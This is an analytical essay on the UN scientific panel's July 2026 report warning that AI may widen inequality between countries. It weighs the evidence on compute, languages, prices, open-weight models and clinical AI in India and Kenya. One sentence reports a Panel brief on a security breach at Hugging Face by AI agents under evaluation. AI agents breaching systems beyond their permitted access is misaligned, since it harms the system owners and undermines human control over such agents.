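# The UN scientific panel's July 2026 warning that AI may widen inequality between countries

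## The UN panel and its July 2026 report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts serving the United Nations, published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. The Panel warned that developing countries lag far behind rich ones in using artificial intelligence (AI) and that American and Chinese companies build almost all the leading systems. It said this disparity "reflects, and may even reinforce, existing inequalities", and that AI "may widen gaps across firms, regions and countries".

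The key word in both sentences is "may". How much readers can conclude from it depends on who the experts are, what the UN allowed them to do and how long they had.

### Where the Panel came from

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a temporary advisory body on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a standing scientific panel and a worldwide forum on AI governance. Governments took up both ideas in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, which the Panel's *FAQ* describes as the first universal agreement between governments on digital cooperation and AI. The UN General Assembly set out the details in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

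That resolution created the Panel, which writes reports, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss them. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, within a week of the report. The Assembly listed "closing the digital divides between and within countries" among the Dialogue's purposes, so inequality was on the agenda before the Panel had any members.

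Negotiators disagreed about how separate the scientists should be from governments. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted a limited channel for governments to offer administrative guidance, and a bigger role in nominating experts. Rich countries opposed any such channel. Nearly everyone agreed that the Panel should be independent of the big technology companies.

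### Who sits on it

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for panel members in the autumn of 2025. The UN's International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. The 19 women and 21 men come from all five regional groups of UN member states. No more than two members may come from the same country or the same employer.

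The Assembly also required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. On 3 March 2026 the members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

The Panel's list of members includes eight people from African countries, four of whom hold university posts in Europe or North America. Most of the 40 members are computer scientists, though the list also includes a philosopher, a physicist and a scholar of children's rights. Few members appear to have a background in economics, which matters for a question about national incomes. The only short biography that mentions the subject is that of Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a former chief economist at the state investment fund GIC. Oweke is concerned that four members have their main jobs at large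 US technology firms. The list shows members at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce.

### What the Panel may and may not do

The General Assembly asked for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain, so the Panel runs no experiments and collects no data of its own. The Panel says its assessments should be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It can tell governments that most of the world's AI computing power is in two countries, but its role does not include telling them what to do about that. It does not set or enforce rules.

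Reporters at the launch pressed the Panel on its lack of policy recommendations, according to the UN's automatic transcript of the briefing. One asked what concrete commitment the Panel would seek in Geneva, given that the United States and China control about 90% of AI computing power. Ressa replied that the Panel's task was to supply the facts and that member states would decide policy. Another reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the work and pollute the evidence. Ressa thought this restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

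The Panel comes close to making recommendations in places. It writes that "proactive investment is needed" for the languages and cultures that current AI leaves out. It also suggests that coalitions of countries may have to pool their money, talent and energy to develop AI, and that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres has proposed, "may help". But the Panel doesn't specify which governments should act, what any of these measures would cost or when they should happen, and the report contains no plan that states could sign.

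The military limit prevents the Panel from examining how much of the gap between countries comes from military competition. This matters because states want AI partly for their armed forces, and the Panel itself expects national security to restrict access to the most powerful models.

### Three months' work

The Panel says it finished the report three months after its first meeting in March 2026. In that time it held one three-day plenary in person and more than 60 virtual meetings. The members first gathered in person in Madrid in April, according to the Panel's home page. Ressa told reporters that the writing took about a month and a half and that the figures run through May.

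That is very quick for this kind of body. Oweke compares it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which takes six to seven years over an assessment, and its counterpart for biodiversity, which takes three. The longer schedules allow extensive review of drafts. The haste is defensible because a seven-year cycle would be useless for AI, where last year's figures are already out of date. But it means that wider consultation with outside experts, which the Panel describes as a next step, comes after publication.

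At the launch, Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on". According to its disclaimer, however, the 40 members affirm only a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether all the members accept the sentences on inequality, or whether some wanted them stronger or weaker.

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the Panel smoothed over scientific disagreement, which its job includes documenting. They add that it gave no account of how it settled disputes or chose its priorities. Dignum sat on the advisory body that first proposed the Panel, so the criticism comes from someone sympathetic to it. The critics also ask whether states can filter the findings, as governments do when they approve the IPCC's summaries line by line.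 The Panel has at least partly answered this question. It claims full discretion over the report's content and, in its *FAQ*, rules out any UN review or approval of its findings.

Tucker and colleagues also object to how the Panel is funded. The General Assembly gave it no new budget but encouraged voluntary contributions, which it wanted made public. The Panel thanks four donors, without giving amounts or conditions: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. Members must disclose their conflicts of interest, but Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations. They say none of this is evidence of capture, but they find it awkward that a body warning about the concentration of AI in rich countries and firms depends on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. Tech Policy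 Press, which ran their article, has also taken Omidyar money, and disclosed it. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) went further and reported close links between the Panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses.

### What a synthesis can establish

A synthesis can bring good existing data to every government at once, but it cannot cover questions that nobody has studied. The Panel can report that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025 because someone had already listed the clusters.

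The Panel acknowledges that studies of AI in poor economies are scarce. Its economic evidence leans towards advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs, and it concedes that policy based on such evidence may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. It also cannot yet draw confident conclusions on some matters, including whether the time AI saves on single tasks raises productivity across a whole economy. If economists cannot settle that for the rich countries they have studied most, forecasts of how far those countries will pull ahead of the others are even less certain.

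The Panel cites few sources for the warning. It cites two studies of generative AI at work for its claim that AI may narrow gaps in skill between people doing the same task. For the claim that AI may widen gaps across firms, regions and countries, and between capital and labour, it cites only a 2024 International Monetary Fund staff note on fiscal policy. The line about reinforcing existing inequalities comes from the executive summary, which has no references. The warning may still be right, but it is a judgement by informed people rather than a measured result.

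The word "may" also does not stand for a particular probability. The Panel has no scale like the IPCC's, which ties words such as "likely" to stated numerical ranges. Tucker and colleagues urge the Panel to adopt one.

The Panel also plans thematic briefs, which are shorter papers on pressing subjects. In July it named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as possible topics. It did not name inequality between countries, but it left the list open. The Panel announced the first brief on 21 September 2026 in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. The brief covers a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating, and deals with human control over such agents. The next annual report, which the Panel's press release calls the first comprehensive one, is due for the second Global Dialogue in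 New York in May 2027. The General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at the session that opens later that year.

### Which countries, and which inequality

Much of the Panel's concern about concentration relates to compute, the chips, data centres and networks that developers need to train and run AI models. Compute matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A country that cannot afford to train a frontier model may still obtain an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download, run and adapt. Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones because users can alter them but lack the training data and other components needed to rebuild them.

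"Global South" is the UN's loose term for developing countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The Panel uses the term without listing the countries, so it is unclear whether China is included. UN bodies often class China as a developing country, but it is the world's second AI power by the Panel's own figures. Including it can change an average for the Global South considerably.

Inequality between countries means differences in their average incomes, while inequality within a country means differences among the people who live there. The two can move in opposite directions. If AI enriched a small class of programmers and owners in a poor country, its average income might get closer to that of rich countries while most of its people saw little change. The Panel's second warning doesn't clearly separate these kinds of inequality, and some of the evidence presented with it concerns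 only inequality within countries. The Panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, and effects near zero in Denmark. These findings about workers within two rich countries have little bearing on whether the income gap between rich and poor countries is growing.

In one place the Panel omits "may" and writes that unequal access to AI "significantly widens the digital divide". But a digital divide is a gap in technology, and showing that it leads to a gap in income requires separate evidence.

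Income gaps can also be measured in relative or absolute terms. Suppose average income is $50,000 a year in one country and $5,000 in another. The ratio is ten to one and the difference is $45,000. Over ten years the rich country's income grows by 20%, to $60,000, and the poor country's by 50%, to $7,500. The relative gap has narrowed to eight to one, but the absolute gap has widened to $52,500. To keep the difference at $45,000, the poor country's income would have had to triple to $15,000.

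Economists usually mean the ratio when they talk about poor countries catching up. The Panel does not say which gap it expects to widen, or over how many years, so people could cite the same decade in the figures above as evidence for or against its warning.

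## The panel's view: access to AI is not enough

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI argues that access to AI does little for a country by itself. A country also needs skills, data, money for reorganisation and working institutions. It needs some influence over the technology, or it will depend on systems it can't inspect or adapt. Poor countries tend to have less of all of these, so they could get the same apps as everyone else and still fall further behind.

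### From a new model to a higher income

The Panel splits the route from AI to income into five stages: technology, access, adoption, diffusion and economic outcomes. Technology determines what is possible. Access means people can reach the technology, for instance over the internet or through an API, a connection that lets one organisation's software use another's model. Adoption means building AI into actual work, production and decisions, and diffusion is the spread of adoption across firms, sectors and countries. The economic outcomes are changes in productivity, jobs and markets.

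Each stage depends on the one before, so disadvantages multiply. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 90% of firms in a rich country have access to AI, half of those adopt it and 60% of the adopters profit from it. Then 27% of all firms gain. If the figures for a poor country are 60%, 25% and 30%, only 4.5% of its firms gain. Its rate of access is a third lower than the rich country's, but its share of firms that gain is five sixths lower. Raising its access to 90% would lift that share only to 6.75%, which is why connecting people may not be enough.

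Nurses in a Tigrinya-speaking town in northern Ethiopia, for example, might want an American AI model to help them decide which patients need a doctor.

First, someone must have built a model that can do this job for these patients. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and the Panel notes that those firms therefore make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. A company in California has little commercial reason to check medical advice in Tigrinya, or to find out which medicines the clinic stocks.

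The clinic then needs electricity, a connection and money for the fees. A quarter of the world's population is still offline. Suppliers can also hold back their best systems. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June it released a model of the same class for general use, with extra safeguards. The clinic and its government have no say in such decisions.

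The Panel emphasizes adoption most because it requires complementary investment, meaning spending on skills, data, workflows and institutions without which a technology brings little benefit. The clinic's nurses need training, including in when to distrust the model. Someone must keep patient records in a usable form, and a doctor must be free to see the patients whom the model flags. The clinic pays for much of this before it knows whether the tool will help. Similarly, electricity reached factories decades before productivity clearly rose, because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors.

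The best evidence for this step is an experiment published in 2025 with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Türkiye. The Panel reports that students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, and students who used a tutoring version that gave guided hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, the ordinary chatbot's users underperformed, while the hints reduced this harm. Both chatbot groups had access to generative AI, so the difference between them came from how the designers had adapted it for learning.

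The evidence from health care is more mixed. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The Panel credits the benefit partly to an existing care network that made sure patients got follow-up treatment. In Rwanda, community health workers responded well to an app that offered clinical support with translation to and from Kinyarwanda, but that finding concerns the workers' opinions, not patients' health. The Panel says similar support in English improved outcomes in Kenya, citing a 2026 study whose lead author, Bilal Mateen, is a Panel member.

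The Panel also reports that an AI assistant in a national health app was 93% accurate when first assessing patients, against 85% for a comparable foreign product. The Panel's only reference is a trade magazine article about a product of Sber, a Russian bank and technology group, so the figures are weaker evidence for building AI locally than they appear.

Even if the first clinic succeeds, hundreds of others may not follow. A donor can pay for one pilot, but the health ministry has to find money and staff for the rest, and city hospitals will probably get both first. The Panel expects AI to spread unevenly for reasons like this. It also notes that new firms can organize their work around AI from the start, which helps countries whose older firms are slow to change.

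At the last stage, the time that nurses save has to turn into more output or better health, and some of the money has to stay in the country. According to the Panel, a few suppliers dominate chips, cloud services and the training of frontier models. This lets them charge rents, meaning prices above what competition would allow. If the model saves the clinic $1,000 a month, the clinic keeps $800 when the supplier charges $200 but only $100 when the supplier charges $900, even though it uses AI just as much.

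The five stages explain how equal access could lead to unequal incomes, but they don't show how often it does. The Panel gives no figures for how much poor countries lose at each stage. It says the question of when availability becomes effective use may need deeper study, and some of its main evidence on the difficulties of adoption comes from American companies.

### The capacity to influence AI

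The Panel first defines the AI divide in the usual way, as the gap between those who have access to AI and those who don't. It then argues that countries also differ in their capacity to influence how AI develops, and describes three capacities that matter.

Infrastructure capacity means physical resources such as data centres and the chips inside them. The Panel believes countries increasingly need compute within their own borders for autonomy, bargaining power and national security. A health service that runs its AI model on domestic computers can keep patient records in the country, and it won't lose the model if a foreign cloud company cuts off its access.

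Talent capacity is the ability to train, attract and keep AI specialists, and to teach everyone else enough to use AI sensibly. Governance and public service capacity is a state's ability to understand, guide, regulate and support AI. For the clinic, that would mean a health ministry with people who could test the model before nurses relied on it.

A weakness in one capacity tends to weaken the others. A country without data centres or testing facilities gives its AI researchers little reason to stay, and without researchers it will struggle to staff a regulator or argue about a technical standard. The Panel says that even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in AI.

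The Panel cites UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, which counts 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, as absent from major AI governance discussions. That is about 60% of the UN's 193 members. UNCTAD also reports that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

UN Geneva (2025) reported this count in April 2025, before the Panel existed. The same number appears in the UN advisory body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, where it means countries that had joined none of seven AI initiatives outside the UN. Some of those initiatives came from the G7 and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries and decide who else can join. A country with able officials could be missing because nobody had invited it, so the count is better evidence of exclusion than of weak capacity. Every UN member can now attend the Global Dialogue, but attending is of limited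 use to a government with no qualified person to send.

### How a country can have access but little control

The Panel warns that countries relying on foreign models, cloud services and data may get to use AI "while losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit". The clinic could face this problem if its trial goes well and the nurses come to depend on the model.

The standards are other people's decisions about what counts as good enough. If the developer tested the model on questions in English about American patients, the clinic relies on the developer's judgement that those tests were good enough. The Panel says that countries without their own AI infrastructure or testing capacity may lose the chance to influence such standards as they emerge.

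The developer also decides what the model should refuse to do and how to detect abuse. The Panel cites research showing that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text than in English. Safeguards may also miss local kinds of misuse. For example, a filter designed around English-language bank fraud could fail to detect a fraudster in East Africa who targets mobile money accounts and writes in a local language.

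Local fit means suiting things like disease patterns, drug names and the way a clinic refers its patients. How far the health ministry can adjust for these depends partly on how the developer releases the model. The Panel rates outsiders' control over a proprietary model as "none" and over an open-weight model as "medium". "None" is too strong, since many companies let customers adapt closed models to some extent, and the Panel suggests that preferential API access would help local developers. Still, the ministry would have more control over an open-weight model, because it could adapt the model itself and keep sensitive data in the country, and the developer couldn't take the model away.

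Open weights also have drawbacks. Adapting a model can weaken its safeguards, and its developer can no longer see or stop misuse. The ministry would still need engineers, computers and enough Tigrinya text to train the model on.

### Languages

The Panel's most detailed example of poor local fit is language. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise current models for only a small fraction of them. The Panel estimates that over 1,000 languages already have the social, economic, digital and data foundations for inclusion in AI but "remain unserved".

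The estimate comes from *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026), whose co-author Anna Korhonen sits on the Panel. The researchers rated how feasible it would be to develop AI for each of 6,003 languages, using data on existing texts and AI tools, internet use, education and other conditions. Excluding languages that AI already serves well, over a thousand had the necessary foundations, but only 597 of them had fewer than three models or other language technologies. "Unserved" therefore overstates the gap for many of the thousand, and "underserved", which the Panel uses elsewhere, is more accurate. The researchers also caution that their rating does not show whether a community wants such tools.

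They also counted the models and datasets for each language on Hugging Face, the leading platform for sharing them, using pages archived each December from 2020 to 2024. The counts roughly follow a power law, in which the language ranked *k* has *C*/*k*^α models, where *C* and α are constants. If α is 1, the tenth language has a tenth as many models as the first. English had about ten times more models than this pattern predicts. It gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while languages near the bottom of the ranking gained about four.

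The number of speakers explains only part of the difference. Among languages with at least one model, a language with ten times as many speakers had about twice as many models on average. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million speakers in Nigeria and neighbouring countries. Occhini and colleagues link the high counts for small European languages to Europe's institutional support for minority languages.

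These counts support the claim that AI developers neglect most languages, but they are weak evidence of how well AI works in any of them. They also leave out closed systems such as ChatGPT, which may handle languages that have few models of their own. Gaps between languages also don't always match gaps between countries. Occhini and colleagues found that California and Queensland have clusters of languages without models, but most speakers of those languages can presumably use English. The clinical tool in Kenya that the Panel cites also worked in English. The gap does the most harm where patients or health workers don't speak a widely used language.

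Tigrinya shows why translation stays poor. *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025) reports that most studies of translation had fewer than 20,000 pairs of matching sentences, and that mistranslations and omissions remained frequent. Another cause, according to *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* (2025), is that companies have limited commercial incentives to prioritise such languages. That paper gives the number of Tigrinya speakers as over 10 million and the Panel's report gives it as 7 to 9 million, both more than the number of Finnish speakers.

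The Panel reports that machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" in Tigrinya, "gonorrhoea" into "diabetes" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. These examples come from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (2025), in which Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 500 English sentences into Tigrinya and 500 into Amharic, Ethiopia's most widely used official language. Half the sentences were general health information from the World Health Organization and half were notes for patients leaving a Boston hospital. Native speakers judged whether each translation kept the meaning and how dangerous any error was, and a doctor who speaks both languages checked their judgements.

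Across the two languages, the translation did not preserve the meaning of 46.6% of the hospital sentences and 38.5% of the general ones. In each language, over 17% of the mistranslated hospital sentences could have created a high clinical risk. "Antibiotics" consistently became "insecticide" in Tigrinya.

Nigatu and colleagues wanted to find many kinds of error, so they chose sentences with many medical terms and made sure to include sentences whose meaning changed a lot when Google Translate put them into the other language and back into English. Their error rates therefore don't represent everyday use. They also didn't watch any patients use the translations.

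A small pilot test allows a fairer comparison between languages, because Nigatu and colleagues picked its 50 sentences at random. In Arabic, 96% of the translations had only clinically insignificant errors, compared with 80% in Hindi. The Bengali, Amharic and Tigrinya translations all included some life-threatening errors. More than 200 million people speak Bengali, so the problem affects widely spoken languages too.

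Nigatu and colleagues also tried two ways to reduce errors without changing Google Translate. Rewording the English with another AI model before translating cut the share of high-risk hospital sentences in Amharic by 3.6 percentage points. Translating into Arabic and then into Tigrinya cut the share in Tigrinya by 6.8 points. But "antibiotics" still came out as "insecticide" with either method. Rewording also added mistakes. In one sentence, a "stump" became the remaining part of the patient's hand, though the original did not specify the limb.

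So a patient at the clinic could go home with dangerous instructions even if the model gave excellent advice in English. The study tested an older tool, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well translate Tigrinya better. But before nurses could safely rely on one, someone who knows both medicine and Tigrinya would have to check it. That takes the talent and public service capacity that the Panel says many countries lack.

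### How strong the warning is

The Panel speaks firmly about gaps in technology but much more cautiously about how those gaps will affect incomes. Its main statements on inequality fall into three groups.

| Kind of statement | The Panel's words | What the words concern |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | "adoption across the global South lagging far behind the global North" | Use of AI |
| Present fact | "AI development and the wealth it creates are highly concentrated" | Who builds AI and profits from it |
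| Present fact | Unequal access "significantly widens the digital divide" | Technology |
| Possible or conditional forecast | "may even reinforce, existing inequalities" | Inequality of an unstated kind |
| Possible or conditional forecast | "may widen gaps across firms, regions and countries" | Gaps of an unstated kind |
| Possible or conditional forecast | "Without these investments, AI risks widening inequality" | Mainly workers and owners of capital |
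| Open question | "Distribution is the unresolved core question" | Who gains from AI |

In its present-tense statements, the Panel does not claim that AI has already widened the income gap between rich and poor countries. It comes closest in the part of the report on security, where it writes that reliance on foreign software, limited local resilience and data gaps "all compound existing inequalities". But it is explaining there why the Global South is more exposed to AI's risks, and it does not mention incomes.

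The Panel thinks AI can create new jobs if it comes with spending on skills, workflows, infrastructure and labour-market institutions. Without that spending, it fears that AI will displace workers and shift wealth from labour to capital. Both effects occur mainly within a country. The same reasoning could apply between countries, since not all of them can afford the spending, but the Panel doesn't say this explicitly.

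In its economics chapter, the Panel asks who will capture the surplus from AI and what will happen to developing economies, but answers neither question. The growth forecasts it cites differ too widely to settle them, so it is wrong to quote the Panel as predicting that poor countries will fall further behind.

The UN's news service altered the warning slightly by adding a condition. Dickinson, in *AI explained*, reported that AI could reinforce global inequalities unless the world closes the gaps in computing, skills and data. In its sentence about reinforcing inequalities, the Panel used "may" but attached no condition. The Panel's website gives the report's "central warning" as safeguards being unable to keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, rather than inequality.

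The Panel also thinks that AI could help poor countries catch up. It says that unequal access widens the digital divide, but that AI also "offers opportunities to narrow the development divide". Both can happen at once, because a country could fall further behind in AI itself while the cheaper tools it does have improve its clinics, schools and farms enough to bring its average income closer to that of rich countries. Rebeca Grynspan, the head of UNCTAD, similarly says that whether AI widens or closes divides depends on choices about investment, governance and who shapes the rules.

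## The view that AI will help poorer countries catch up

People who expect AI to narrow the gap point to the same shortages as the Panel, but they think the shortages make AI more valuable. A district with one doctor for 50,000 people should gain more from cheap medical advice than a city where anyone can see a specialist within a week. If the same holds for teachers, agronomists and engineers, AI could raise incomes by a larger percentage in poor countries than in rich ones, which it must do to shrink the ratio between them.

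The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, published in November 2025, makes a cautious version of this argument. The World Bank sees promise in "Small AI", its term for simple, affordable applications that run on everyday devices such as mobile phones. Farmers can use a basic smartphone to identify crop pests, and health workers can screen for diseases without continuous broadband, according to the World Bank's *Data and AI*. Middle-income countries, where about three quarters of the world's people live, already accounted for more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, by the World Bank's count.

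But the World Bank also finds that adoption "remains very limited in low-income economies". The Panel cites the Bank's report to support its claim that AI has brought limited, uneven or harmful results where skills, data and institutions were missing. The two bodies differ mainly over how much simple tools can do before those are in place.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026), whose co-authors include Anja Sautmann of the World Bank, starts from the bolder idea that language models could improve health workers' decisions "without requiring substantial infrastructure to deploy". If so, AI could help patients in a poor country before the country repairs its health system.

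### Falling prices

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling about 13-fold a year. The article summarises Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI. Epoch tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess over three years. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, but less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

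The rate at which an AI capability's price falls gives a rough estimate of how long a poor country has to wait for it. Suppose people in a rich country earn *R* times as much as people in a poor one, and the price falls by a factor of *f* each year. After ln *R* / ln *f* years, the poor country can buy the capability for the same share of its income as the rich country pays today. If incomes are ten to one and the price falls 13-fold a year, the wait is about eleven months. If incomes are fifty to one, it is about a year and a half.

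The price of a given level of AI performance falls more slowly as that level gets older, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold two years later. Estimates also vary a lot between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) quotes earlier research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.23-fold on another. Even at the slower of those two rates, a country with a tenth of a richer country's income would wait only about two years for the price to fall tenfold.

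That argument strongly supports the claim that poor countries will get today's AI soon, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they will catch up, because by then rich countries will have something better. How much the delay matters depends on the task. Last year's model may be good enough to detect pneumonia in a child, but not to defend a bank against hackers who have this year's model.

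The price of the model is also only part of the cost of using AI. Suppose a clinic spends $2,000 a month on an AI project, with $200 going to the model and the rest to training, electricity, record-keeping and checking. If the model's price fell 13-fold in a year, the clinic's bill would fall by only 9%. This is why the Panel emphasizes complementary investment. Nobody has shown that the cost of training nurses is falling as fast as the price of models.

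Roodman and Bye themselves warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to AI's market price. Nils Lehr, commenting under their article, adds that investors are covering large losses at AI companies. Part of the fall in price may therefore come from a subsidy that could end.

### Open-weight models

Poor countries can lose access to a cheap foreign service, but not to an open-weight model that they have already downloaded. The best open-weight models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the most capable models by a year or less on several measures, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A powerful graphics card can cost more than the average person in a low-income country earns in a year, so Epoch is too generous in calling models that run on a personal computer "accessible for billions of people". But a hospital can share one card among its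 staff, which would give it a model roughly as capable as the best of the year before.

Optimists also value open weights because local developers can adapt them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, adapted a closed model instead, building a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Penda fitted the model to Kenya without retraining it, by giving it written instructions, a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of good answers. It designed the tool so that it could replace GPT-4o with another model. It chose GPT-4o over slower "reasoning" models that gave better answers, because clinicians needed advice before they had made their decisions.

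A model from last year would probably be good enough for a clinic like this, which strengthens the case for open weights. Open weights would mainly give the clinic control over its access to the model and over its patient records, since Penda's clinicians work in English and a closed model already suits them fairly well.

Users may not switch to open models to save money either. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), argues that open models threaten the leading AI companies less than they appear to, because those companies' models are getting cheaper too. If he is right, many users in poor countries will stay with services that a foreign company can switch off.

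The Panel also values the independence that open weights bring, but using open-weight models well takes skill. Penda's clinical and technical staff and the supplier of its medical records system made hundreds of design decisions together before the tool worked well. Few health ministries in the poorest countries could spare such a team. Criminals can also adapt open-weight models, so if the Global South is as vulnerable to misuse as the Panel believes, the countries that benefit most from these models may also be the most harmed by them.

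### Expertise where specialists are scarce

The biggest example comes from India. Photographs of the retina can reveal diabetic retinopathy early enough for treatment, but India does not have enough ophthalmologists to read them. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes how health workers with no training in eye care can use AI to screen patients and refer them.

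The programme that the Panel praises is in the southern state of Tamil Nadu, where Aravind Eye Hospitals have used a system from Google and its sister company Verily to screen more than 600,000 patients. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked the system's ratings of 4,537 of these patients' photographs, one per patient, against the judgement of three ophthalmologists. The system caught 97.0% of the severe cases and wrongly rated 3.6% of the other patients as severe. It rated the severe cases it missed as moderate, so it still referred those patients to a clinic.

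These results are very good, but they make the system look somewhat better than it is. Brant and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, left out photographs on which the ophthalmologists could not agree, and these were probably among the hardest. The system also could not grade about a fifth of the photographs, and about a third of those from patients over 60. It referred all the patients whose photographs it could not grade, which adds to the specialists' work.

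The Panel writes that the screening saved thousands of patients from preventable blindness. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme referred at least 22,200 patients with severe disease, but they don't report how many were treated or kept their sight. The Panel's claim is plausible, since half of untreated eyes with a severe form of the disease go blind within five years. But it is unclear how much AI contributed, because ophthalmologists examined every patient at the hospital sites and reviewed cases remotely at Aravind's smaller vision centres. Only the diabetes clinics relied on a photograph and the AI's grade without a full eye examination.

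The Panel also cites Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) for the Indian programme, but their study, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, took place at eleven clinics in Thailand. Nurses struggled with poor lighting and slow internet connections, and the system rejected about a fifth of their photographs. The study is weak evidence about India, but it supports the Panel's view that a tool needs working infrastructure around it.

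The Panel generalises from the Indian study that AI has brought measurable benefits where referral routes, clinical capacity and follow-up care already existed. This is sensible, but a single study of a well-organised network can't establish it. Researchers would have to compare such networks with places that lack them.

Kenya is a better test of the AI itself, because researchers there compared clinicians who had it with clinicians who did not. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, provide most of the country's primary care. At Penda, AI Consult checks their notes during each visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. If the signal is red, they must read a warning before they continue. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold.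 A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics after Penda had given the tool to half of its clinicians. Independent doctors who reviewed visit notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group, or one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer in every 14. When staff telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers included employees of Penda and OpenAI. Because the reviewers worked from written notes, better note-taking may account for part of the improvement.

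*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes a later randomised trial of the tool's effects on patients' health at 16 Penda clinics. In the trial, 52 clinical officers had the tool and 51 did not. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. According to the medical education outlet ReachMD, treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with AI and 2.0% of visits without it, which was not a significant difference. The clinicians with AI did keep better records and draw up better treatment plans.

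The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. If the two groups were about the same size, each had only about 100 failures. A tool that prevented one failure in ten would have lowered the count by about ten, and random variation could easily hide a difference that small. Detecting modest gains would take more than 100,000 patients, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service.

The randomised trial does not support the Panel's statement that AI support improved outcomes in Kenya, if "outcomes" means patients' health. Bilal Mateen, the Panel member who led the study the Panel cites, is also an author of the trial, which appeared five days before the Panel's report. Mateen said that the technology appears safe and improves some decisions, but that turning this into measurable benefit for patients is "much more challenging".

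Penda also had advantages that most clinics in poor countries lack. It had kept electronic records since 2017. In 2019 and 2020 it added simple software, without generative AI, that reminded clinicians how to treat some common conditions. Along with other improvements, these reminders raised compliance with guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. Clinicians had to click a button to use the first version of AI Consult, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The later version ran automatically, and its effect grew after managers encouraged staff to use it. This fits the Panel's argument well, but also suggests that some clinics could gain more from basic software than from AI.

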